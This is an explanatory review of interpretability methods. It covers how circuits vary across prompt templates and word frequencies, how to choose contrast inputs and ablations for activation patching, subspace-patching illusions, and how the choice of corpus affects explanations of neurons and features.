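Wu and colleagues studied the effect of wording by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from different templates. They made the circuits large enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on average, then compared every pair. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups that had almost no circuit edges in common, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Circuits also differed between templates in IOI and the year task, and in Pythia-160M.

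Some of the difference between templates may come from the contrast inputs. In the prompt "The teachers the parent", the verb that follows has to agree with "parent", and the contrast input changes only that last word, so the information about the subject is already at the end of the prompt. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the contrast input changes "senators like" to "senator likes", and attention heads have to move that information to the end. The two prompts could produce different circuits even if the model handled agreement the same way once the information was there.

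These two prompts also provided a test of whether circuits are interchangeable. Their circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, so they shared 164 edges. Wu and colleagues ran each prompt with the other prompt's circuit and measured the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones:

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
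|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The exchange worked fairly well in one direction and failed in the other. Wu and colleagues interpret the negative score as the borrowed circuit pushing the answer the wrong way. But a circuit that transmitted nothing would also score negative, because everything outside the circuit carried values from the contrast input, which favours the wrong verb form. The result shows that the borrowed circuit didn't perform the task. That is enough to make transfer between templates doubtful, though the result comes from a single pair of prompts.

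*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* supports the same conclusion with a method that uses no contrast inputs. Its IOI prompts were balanced across 15 wordings and two name orders. The circuits depended mainly on name order in GPT-2 small, where they formed two clusters, and on wording in Pythia-160M, where they formed more, smaller clusters. A researcher who balanced name order but used only one wording would have covered the main difference in GPT-2 small but missed most of the variation in Pythia-160M.

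The study also traces signals, the parts of a component's output that cause a later head to attend to a particular word. One of the name movers, head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, receives very different signals depending on the order of the names. When the recipient is the second name, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes first, the head relies instead on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure.

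This is close to the shortcut that balancing is meant to expose. If the giver always comes first in the prompts, a researcher might conclude that GPT-2 small finds the recipient by looking for the second name, and would have evidence from inside the model to support that conclusion. The descriptions are less certain than the clusters, because one language model wrote them and another judged them. By the study's own test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that worked better than chance.

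Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since nobody can list every way of expressing the task. They also tested models trained to have very few non-zero weights, hoping these would have to reuse one circuit for all templates. Overlap between templates did rise as the number of weights fell, but on one of the two tasks they used, overlap between different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the models may just have been using the same components for more purposes.

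### Sample-wise variance

Miller and colleagues found extreme faithfulness scores on single prompts, but Wu and colleagues think these are mostly harmless. Their version of faithfulness measures how far the preference for the right answer shifts between the contrast input and the original, then divides the circuit's shift by the model's. If the model's preference hardly shifts on a prompt, the score can be huge even when the circuit is nearly right.

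| | Model's response | Circuit's response | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 5.0 |

In this invented example, the circuit is closer to the model on the second prompt but gets a much worse score. The average of the two scores is 2.95, whereas dividing the circuit's total response by the model's gives 0.50 ÷ 0.51 = 0.98. Wu and colleagues recommend using totals for this reason. In their experiments, the worst scores came from prompts where the model's response was close to zero, and the gap between the circuit and the model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

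Errors in opposite directions can still cancel out in the totals, so researchers should also report the average size of the gap.

### Different circuits that do the same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different circuits mean different mechanisms, as the studies of wording could suggest. It changed the vocabulary of the prompts while keeping the task and format the same.

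The task was to copy a word from a list of unrelated words. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model has to output the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training text. Each band had 703 lower-case words, with the same mix of lengths across bands. A fifth set of prompts used words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. Three samples for each set and five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

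The circuits were found with ACDC, a method that removes edges one at a time and keeps only those whose removal noticeably changes the output. The circuits looked specialised, since in every model those from the same band overlapped more than those from different bands. But the difference was small, and repeated samples from the same band also produced quite different circuits.

| Pythia model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
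|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

The last column tests whether the edges found in only one set of prompts do anything special for that set. Makou and colleagues started with a core of edges found in all five sets, added the edges found in only one, and measured how much the circuit's accuracy rose:

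Transfer efficiency = average gain on the other four sets ÷ gain on the edges' own set

In Pythia-160M, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.304 on their own set and 0.282 on the others, so the transfer efficiency was 0.282 ÷ 0.304 = 93%. It would have been close to zero if the edges had helped only on their own set. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.03.

The edges found in all five sets were not enough to serve as a shared core, and in the 1.4B model they kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges found in at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M. Swapping activations at the last position between prompts from different bands gave similar results. In the models above 70M, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time, whichever band it came from.

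Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". They attribute it to the model having several routes for the same information, so that removing any one changes little. ACDC has to keep at least one route, and slight differences between prompts can determine which. Méloux and colleagues had already found this kind of ambiguity in small networks trained on logical functions, where many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error.

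The circuits weren't completely interchangeable. In the 1.4B model, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, but circuits found on the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. That is plausible, and the asymmetry mostly reversed on a second task, where the circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger. But a researcher who used only common words would still have found a circuit that worked less well on rare ones.

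### A positive control for the transfer test

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect a difference when there is one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give an answer it memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads from the later layers damaged copying but not memory, and removing the MLPs did the reverse, which confirmed that these models used different parts for the two rules.

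On these six models, the same procedure gave an average Jaccard index of 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a transfer efficiency of −6%. The test can therefore detect two cleanly separated mechanisms, but it might still miss mechanisms that overlap or compete inside a model trained on ordinary text.

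### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

The result of a transfer test also depends on which edges outside the circuit the researcher leaves intact. An edge-level evaluation keeps normal values only on the circuit's own edges, while a source-level evaluation keeps them on all outgoing edges of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. If the circuit contains one of a head's 50 outgoing edges, a source-level evaluation leaves the other 49 intact too.

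Makou and colleagues found that source-level evaluation raised accuracy for the core of edges found in all five sets by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. An incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly perfect, and two circuits with the same components can look interchangeable when their edges are not. Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level evaluation for any comparison between circuits. Most earlier circuit studies evaluated whole components, so their scores aren't comparable with edge-level ones.

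### What the frequency study leaves open

Makou and colleagues varied only word frequency, in one family of models. They repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement and got transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99%, but didn't repeat the activation swaps or the source-level comparison. Their copying test could reliably detect an accuracy advantage only if it was at least about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

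The circuits also record only which components are connected. If two frequency bands used the same edge at different positions in the text, or sent different features through it, their circuits would look the same. This could matter because the IOI study that traced signals found one head receiving different information in different name orders. Frequency does affect at least one part of how the models work, since all five reached their answers in later layers for rare words than for common ones.

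### Template against frequency

The researchers changed different things, so these findings may not conflict. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves every word's position and role the same. A new template can change which word determines the answer, where that word appears, and what comes between it and the end of the prompt. A model is therefore more likely to use different mechanisms when the template changes.

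The studies also measured different things. The case for separate circuits rests mainly on structural overlap, whereas Makou and colleagues showed that circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.37 can do the same job. They point out that the prompt-by-prompt IOI study didn't test whether its circuits transfer. But the circuits Makou and colleagues found overlapped almost as much between bands as within them. Wu and colleagues found substantial overlap within each group of templates and almost none between groups, which is much harder to attribute to sampling noise.

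An experiment that combined the two approaches could decide between the readings. Both teams studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-160M, so that would be a natural place to start:

1. Draw at least three samples of prompts from each template and find a circuit on each.
2. Compare the Jaccard index within templates with the index between them.
3. Score every circuit on every template with edge-level evaluation, using circuits of equal size so that larger ones have no advantage.
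4. Find the edges that most templates share, add the edges specific to one template, and calculate the transfer efficiency.
5. Swap activations between templates at matching points, such as the subject noun and the last word, to check whether the same edges carry the same information.

If the circuits transfer well between templates, their structures differ mostly because the search can return any of several equivalent circuits. If they don't transfer between templates, but circuits from repeated samples of one template do transfer to each other's samples, the model uses different mechanisms for different templates. Templates whose contrast inputs change the same word should be compared with each other, separately from the rest, because otherwise a failure to transfer could come from the contrast rather than the wording.

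Circuits may transfer within each of the two groups that Wu and colleagues found but not between them. The model would then have two mechanisms for what people regard as one task. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. That definition would also need a transfer test, because comparing edges alone could split one mechanism into many.

### Reporting results by template

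Until such experiments exist, an average over templates can hide the most important result. For each template, a study can report

- how many prompts the researchers generated and how many they kept,
- how often the model is right before any filtering,
- how faithful the circuit is, and how much that varies between samples, and
- how well a circuit found on the other templates works on this one.

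To get the last figure, the researcher only has to leave out one template at a time and repeat the search. Prompts designed to break the explanation, such as IOI sentences that repeat both names, should stay in a separate test set so they don't influence the search.

Makou and colleagues recommend taking at least three samples, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the edges that appear in most of them. On the copying task, this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Researchers should first do this separately for each template. If they pool the templates and one supplies most of the prompts, the edges they keep will mostly be the ones needed for that template.

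## Choosing contrast inputs for patching and ablation

A patching study needs contrast inputs as well as task prompts, to supply the replacement values. A component that gives the same output on both sets of inputs looks unimportant, even if the task depends heavily on it.

Researchers have used at least three kinds of contrast for indirect object identification (IOI). For the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", they would be:

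| Contrast | Example | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the giver | "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | Which name repeats, its position, and the right answer | One name occurs twice |
| Swap the order | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | The position of the repeated name | The repeated name and the right answer |
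| Use three names | "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to" | The names, and whether any name repeats | The grammar |

If a head signals only that some name occurs twice, its output changes when the contrast has three different names, but not when the researcher changes the giver or swaps the order of the names. Those last two contrasts would therefore miss the head. None of the three contrasts can show how the model predicts that the next word should be a name, because a name comes next in every sentence.

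In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for two duplicate token heads in GPT-2 small. They detected neither when they changed the giver's name, possibly in part because both prompts repeated a name. That probably isn't the whole reason, since the position of the repeated name did change. When they instead obscured the giver's name with random noise, they detected one of the two heads on two of their three measures.

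### An average that kept half the solution

Wang and colleagues made a mistake of this kind in an early version of the IOI study. To test their circuit, they switched off heads by mean ablation, using averages over IOI prompts from the same template. They wanted to remove each head's contribution to the task without disrupting the rest of the model. But switching off the duplicate token and induction heads, which detect the repeated name, had little effect.

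Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the averages still told later heads that a name was repeated, though not which one.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a duplicate token head outputs two numbers. The first is 1 if John is the repeated name, −1 if Mary is, and 0 if neither is. The second is 1 if any name repeats and 0 if none does. With John and Mary repeated equally often, the averages are

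- over IOI prompts: half of (1, 1) plus half of (−1, 1) = (0, 1)
- over three-name prompts: (0, 0)

Suppose the first number adds 0.5 to the logit difference on a prompt that repeats John, and the second adds 1.5. Replacing the head's output with the IOI average lowers the logit difference by 0.5, while replacing it with the three-name average lowers it by the full 2.0. A researcher who averaged over IOI prompts would miss three-quarters of the head's effect.

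The average can keep even more if all the prompts have the same name order. The repeated name is then always in the same position, so the average also contains that position, which GPT-2 small relies on more than the name itself.

Wang and colleagues fixed the mistake by switching to three-name sentences, but still computed a separate average for each template. The fifth word might be a verb in one template and a noun in another, so averaging over all templates would also have removed grammatical information they wanted to keep.

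They could recognise the problem because they expected these heads to matter. Researchers who started with the same ablation but without that expectation might have left the heads out of the circuit.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

A third number in the example helps to compare the types of replacement. Suppose the head also outputs a 5 on every sentence, and later layers have come to rely on it. On a prompt that repeats John, its output is (1, 1, 5), and a researcher could replace it with any of these:

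| Replacement | Which name | Whether one repeats | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over IOI prompts | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Average over three-name prompts | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Value from one IOI prompt that repeats Mary | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| Value from one three-name prompt | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Zero ablation needs no contrast inputs, which avoids the risk of choosing bad ones. But it also removes the constant part of the component's output, and the model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Zero ablation makes most sense for studying what would happen if someone deleted the component, for example to make the model smaller.

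The weakness of mean ablation is that the average may be a value the component never produces. The IOI average of (0, 1, 5) represents a repeated name that is neither John nor Mary, which doesn't occur in any prompt in the set.

Resampling replaces a component's value with its value on one other input, and Heimersheim and Nanda treat "resample ablation" as another name for activation patching. The component really produces this value, but the value can introduce new information as well as remove the old. For example, when the correct answer is Mary, a value from a prompt that repeats Mary steers later heads away from Mary and pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Researchers need to average the effect over many contrast inputs so that the result doesn't depend on what one of them happens to contain.

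Another option is to corrupt the input with noise. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing a word by a similar one. To add noise, they took random numbers with about three times the usual spread of the model's token vectors and added them to the key word's vector. They then restored components one at a time to see which brought back the right answer.

On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, the two methods gave different results. With noise, the effect of restoring groups of MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues reported in 2022 using the same kind of noise. With word replacement, the peak was barely visible. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement.

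On IOI, noise made one head look harmful that Wang and colleagues had found helpful. This head, number 10 in layer 0, normally attends from the second "John" back to the first, but it receives the noisy vector directly, and this attention largely disappeared. Under word replacement, the name movers kept their normal attention pattern with the two names exchanged. Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement because the new sentence is still the kind the model was already handling. They don't claim the noise results are false. On some arithmetic tasks, word replacement gave the sharper peaks.

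### How much the replacement can change a score

Miller and colleagues concluded that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. In the invented example, a circuit tested with the IOI average only has to work out which name repeats, because the ablated heads still provide the information that one does. With the three-name average, it also has to detect the repetition, and with zero ablation, it has to do both without the constant.

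Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a recent example of how far apart the scores can be. They introduce CircuitKIT, a software library with six tests for circuits, two of which differ mainly in their replacement values. The patching test gives everything outside the circuit its value on the contrast input, and the ablation test sets everything outside to zero in the experiments below. Both divide the circuit's shift in logit difference from the contrast input by the full model's shift, so a score of 1 is the ideal. For IOI in GPT-2 small, four discovery methods scored as follows:

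| Discovery method | Patching | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The three EAP methods all estimate importance from gradients but measure those gradients in different places. Their scores are indistinguishable under patching, but under zero ablation one scores four times as high as another. CD-T, which doesn't use gradients, comes last of the four under patching and first under zero ablation. It scored well on both tests, yet none of its 15 top-ranked components is among the 15 IOI heads from the published circuit that Seth and colleagues used for comparison.

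These circuits were also large. Each kept about 70% of the model's components, which makes a perfect patching score less impressive.

Seth and colleagues then used EAP-IG to find IOI circuits in six models. The patching scores were between 0.91 and 1.00, while the ablation scores ranged from 0.24 for Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 for Phi-2. Some of this spread may reflect differences between the models, such as how much each relies on constant outputs. The GPT-2 small results are better evidence about the effect of the replacement values because the model and task stay the same.

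The right score depends on the purpose. Seth and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted a model's accuracy after they stored its less important components at lower precision. Across nine ways of ranking components, the ablation score correlated with the remaining accuracy (0.73), but the patching score didn't reliably correlate with it (0.23). When they instead deleted components from one model, rankings with higher patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy (a correlation of −0.78 across ten rankings). The samples are small, but they suggest that researchers should choose a replacement that resembles the change whose effects they want to predict.

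### Matching everything except the feature under study

A contrast input should resemble the original in every way except the one under study, including its format, which is easy to overlook. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with a method that steers a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations. Although it isn't a patching method, it also finds the relevant parts of the model by comparing two sets of text.

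The method looks for connections between sparse autoencoder features in neighbouring layers and scores each by

share of target prompts on which it is active − share of contrast prompts on which it is active.

It keeps the 30 highest-scoring connections and builds the steering vectors from their features. One target behaviour is sycophancy, which here means agreeing with the opinion of whoever asks a multiple-choice question.

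Suppose one connection responds to lettered answer options and is active on every target prompt, while another responds to the pressure to agree and is active on 60% of them. If the contrast set contains Wikipedia articles, the options connection might be active on none of them and the agreement connection on 10%. The options connection then scores 1.0 and the agreement connection 0.5, so connections that respond to the format could fill all 30 places. If the contrast set is also multiple-choice, the options connection scores 0 and the agreement connection can rank above it.

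Saadatinia and colleagues kept the target prompts fixed and tried four contrast sets on Gemma-2-2B. The table shows how much the average probability of each behaviour fell after steering.

| Contrast set | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.167 | 0.070 |
| New sample of the same kind | 0.191 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| General web text | 0.118 | 0.000 |

Steering against toxicity worked with every set, probably because toxicity depends on content, and ordinary text lacks toxic content whatever its format. Sycophancy steering failed completely without the multiple-choice format, but matching the format was not sufficient. Even a new sample of the right kind reduced the effect to 0.014, below the 0.02 that Saadatinia and colleagues use elsewhere as the minimum for a meaningful result.

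For most patching studies, the contrast should also change the model's answer. Seth and colleagues warn that if both prompts have the same answer, their discovery methods have nothing to trace and the denominator of their score is close to zero. Their library can generate contrasts by replacing a name with another of the same type, replacing a word with another of the same part of speech, or swapping who does what to whom. It uses paraphrases and irrelevant extra sentences only to test a finished circuit, because those should not change the answer.

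The name-order experiment in the IOI study is an exception. The right answer was "Mary" in both prompts, but patching the S-inhibition heads still switched the model to "John" on average. A contrast prompt with the same answer can therefore be useful when a researcher patches one signal and already has an idea of what it contains.

The two prompts usually also need the same number of tokens, so that each position has a counterpart. Seth and colleagues discarded 69 of their 334 pairs of harmful and harmless requests because the lengths didn't match, which may have changed the mix of requests.

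### When a patch creates a state that no input produces

Replacement values can each come from a real sentence and still form a combination that no single sentence would produce. For example, a circuit test on IOI runs some heads on a sentence about John and Mary and others on a sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi. Some of what the researchers measure may then be the model's reaction to the mixture. Backup name movers, for instance, take over the copying only when the usual heads stop working.

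The problem is worse when researchers patch only part of an activation, for example by replacing its value along a direction thought to represent a feature and leaving the rest alone. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024) shows that such a patch can change the model's answer in the expected way without affecting the mechanism the model normally uses.

For example, in a toy network modelled on theirs, the input x is either 1 or −1, and the correct output is x. The network computes three hidden values, (x, x, 0), and outputs the first plus twice the third. The second value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the third could affect the output but is always 0.

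A researcher looking for the direction that represents x tries one that points equally along the second and third numbers:

1. On x = 1, the hidden numbers are (1, 1, 0) and the output is 1. Along the chosen direction, the value is the average of the last two numbers, 0.5.
2. On x = −1, the hidden numbers are (−1, −1, 0), and the value along the direction is −0.5.
3. To patch the second run into the first, the researcher lowers the last two numbers by 1 each, so that their average becomes −0.5. The hidden numbers are now (1, 0, −1).
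4. The output is 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1.

The output has changed exactly as if the researcher had found the network's representation of x. But the first number, which the network really uses, is still 1. The patch used the variation in the second number to activate the third, which is inactive on every real input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass information about which position to avoid to the name movers in layers 9 to 11. The MLP in layer 8 sits between them but isn't part of the IOI circuit. The researchers used distributed alignment search, an optimisation method, to look for a direction in the MLP's neurons that would make the model behave as if the names were in the other order. They did the same for the residual stream after layer 8, then patched between prompts that differed only in name order.

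| What they patched | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% |
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% (a small rise) |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the name movers can't read | 127.5% |
| The whole residual stream at the last word | 123.6% |

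A fall of more than 100% means that the model usually prefers the wrong name. In the residual stream, the direction and the whole activation have similar effects, as they should if the direction carries the position signal. In the MLP, the direction has a large effect while the whole layer has almost none, and most of the direction's effect disappears when the part of it that can't influence the output by itself is removed. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so that effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP had learned about names.

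They also found such directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Patching one could make the model name a different city for a landmark, although patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. They argue that the problem is probably common, because it can arise in any unused MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The argument is informal, and they tested only the two tasks.

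Whether to call this an illusion depends on the claim. The direction in the MLP influences which name the model chooses, so it might be good enough for someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour. But it is misleading as evidence of how the model chooses a name on ordinary sentences. Patching directions can still be valid, since the same search found a valid direction in the residual stream. Every later component reads from the residual stream, so the position signal can't bypass a patch there as it bypasses the MLP.

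Zero ablation can also put a model in an unnatural state. Seth and colleagues found a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. The circuit contained 256 of the model's 364 components and recovered 85% of the model's behaviour under patching. When they set the other 108 components to zero, the score fell to −2.61, meaning the circuit favoured refusal even less on harmful requests than the full model did on harmless ones. They interpret this as the reduced model preferring to comply, but a model with nearly a third of its components at zero may just be broken, and their measure reduces refusal to a choice between two outcomes. Replacing those components with their averages on harmless requests would be a useful comparison.

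Steering carries the same risk, and a good result on the target behaviour can hide the damage. Saadatinia and colleagues check for it with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. When they applied an older steering method to one layer of Gemma-2-2B, toxicity fell by 0.101 and perplexity rose to 1.31 times normal. When they applied it to four layers, toxicity fell by the same amount, but perplexity rose to 6.37 times normal. Very low perplexity can also be a bad sign, since repetitive text is easy to predict. In a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, their own method reduced perplexity to between 6% and 10% of normal. This passes their criteria, but readers would need to see the text before concluding that the model was unharmed.

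### Checks for a published study

A reader can check most of these problems from the description of the method and a few example prompts:

1. Put a prompt next to its contrast input and list what they have in common. The experiment can't show which components detect any of those things.
2. If the researchers used averages, find out which sentences they averaged over. If those sentences also perform the task, the averages may contain part of the solution.
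3. Check that the model's answer changes between the prompt and the contrast. If it doesn't, the researchers should explain what they expect the patch to change.
4. Look for results with a second type of replacement. If there is only one, the faithfulness score may not hold for any other.
5. Compare the circuit with a random one of the same size. The Gemma-2-2B circuit for IOI had a perfect patching score but did only 1.2 times as well as random circuits.
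6. If the researchers patched a direction, look for the effect of patching the whole component. A direction that has a large effect inside a component that has almost none may work by activating something the model doesn't normally use.
7. Look for evidence that the model still works after the intervention, such as samples of its text or its accuracy on an unrelated task.

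## Choosing text for explaining features and data for training probes

Some interpretability studies don't need templates or contrast inputs. To find out what a neuron or feature responds to, researchers usually run the model on a large corpus of text and read the passages that most activate that neuron or feature. To build a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as harmful intent from the model's activations, they collect examples with and without that property. In both cases, the text they choose affects the result.

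### The BERT illusion

The best-known warning about this is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of a language model that Google released in 2018. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora and took one vector of 768 numbers from the last layer for each sentence. They treated each position in the vector as a neuron and looked for the sentences on which that neuron's value was highest.

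For neuron 221, three of the corpora suggested three different meanings:

| Corpus | Sentences in corpus | What activated neuron 221 most |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Historical events, with the date at the start |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

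Someone who had used only the Quora questions could reasonably have called this a song-title neuron. The model was the same each time, and many other neurons behaved the same way.

To check that they weren't imagining the patterns, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, and others were the top ten for a random direction, which is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons. The rest were ten random sentences from a corpus. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not whether its sentences were random. Two annotators judged each set:

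| Sentences shown | Number | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were real in the sense that people agreed on them far more often than they did for random sentences. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

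In the table, random directions produced patterns as often as single neurons did, though the samples are small. We would not expect a model to store a concept in an arbitrary mixture of neurons, so a clear theme in a neuron's top ten sentences is weak evidence that the model uses the neuron to represent that theme.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. One is that the corpora occupy such different regions of the space of sentence vectors that a simple classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. The highest-scoring sentences from Quora and from the novels therefore lie in different regions and needn't resemble each other.

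That explains why the patterns differ. The second cause explains why there are patterns at all. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the top ten are often neighbours with a shared subject. Similarly, the ten northernmost villages in Italy are mostly German-speaking, and the ten northernmost in Spain are in Galicia, where people speak Galician. Someone who saw only the Italian list might conclude that "north" means "German-speaking".

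The third cause is that people see patterns too readily. One annotator recorded 1.6 patterns per set, while another recorded 0.56.

The study distinguishes three ways in which a model can represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. Moving along it from any starting point leads to more sentences about, say, mathematics.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies.
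- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction at all.

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the first two by sorting each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counting how often a given token occurred in each group. If the count rose at every step or fell at every step, they treated the token as a sign of a concept along that neuron. Five random counts would pass this test 1.7% of the time (2 of the 120 possible orders). In a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs passed, but only 1.9% passed in all four corpora.

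If passing in one corpus were independent of passing in another, about 0.5% of pairs would pass in all four (0.270 × 0.227 × 0.296 × 0.278). The actual figure is nearly four times as high, so BERT probably does have some global concepts. They are rare, though, and most of what a researcher would find in one corpus is true there but false elsewhere, which is a small-scale example of Olah's worry.

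A dataset-level concept still correctly describes the model on that corpus, but it is a mistake to state the claim without naming the corpus. The study also used one vector per sentence, from the last layer of a model that is now old, and examined two earlier layers only informally. Most researchers now study individual tokens in context, and features instead of neurons.

### Showing more than the top examples

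Reading only the passages that activate a feature most strongly is still a common way to label it. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this as the most straightforward method, but notes that these passages often contain irrelevant phrases that obscure the concept.

Sampling beyond a feature's strongest examples helps to explain it. Suppose the ten strongest examples are all wine reviews. Weaker activations might come from descriptions of coffee, perfume and wet paint, which would suggest that the feature responds to tastes and smells in general. If passages about wine exports didn't activate it, that would rule out wine as its subject.

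Researchers usually give a language model example texts for a feature and ask it to write the explanation. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a prompt containing the highest-activating examples, more examples from each level of activation, and random passages on which the feature is inactive. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar mix of the highest-activating, lowest-activating and inactive documents. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) still used only top examples for its set of annotated features, ranking examples from Neuronpedia by peak activation and keeping at most 12 for each feature.

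Researchers now also test explanations on new passages, which is the other main improvement since the BERT study. In a detection test, a second language model uses the explanation to predict which passages activate the feature. In a simulation test, it predicts the feature's activation on every token. These tests catch explanations that fit only the examples used to generate them.

Detection tests can't catch a dataset-level concept if the new passages come from the same corpus as the explanation. "Questions about the meaning of a song" would probably pass a detection test on unused Quora questions, because it describes what activates neuron 221 in that corpus. The test has to include passages from another corpus.

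### How much the scores depend on the text

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured what happens to these scores when the text changes. They studied about 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. The text came from four corpora: the Pile (a large mixed collection), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub. They also varied the random sample of examples, the language model that wrote the explanations, and the wording of the explanations.

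They report reliability, which compares lasting differences between features with changes in the same feature's score:

reliability = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

If one feature scores 0.9 on the Pile and 0.5 on C4, and another does the reverse, the average is 0.7 on both corpora, but which feature has the better explanation depends on the corpus. Reliability is low in such a case, and estimates of it from data can be slightly negative. Van der Ben and colleagues count reliability below 0.5 as poor.

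| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Random sample of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The choice of text mattered much more than the choice of explaining model. Across the study's four tests, reliability between corpora ranged from 0.018 to 0.414. This was almost invisible in the averages. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora.

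Some of the disagreement between corpora could reflect real differences in their text. For example, a feature for Python syntax should score differently on Wikipedia than on code. But the Pile and C4 are both general text, and the ten features with the best simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 less than two random sets of ten would.

Reliability was also very low when only the random sample changed, and features specialising in particular corpora can't explain that. Scores for individual features are therefore too noisy to show whether features mean different things in different corpora, as the BERT study showed neurons do. Before studying the best-scoring features further, a researcher should repeat the test on a second sample from the same corpus.

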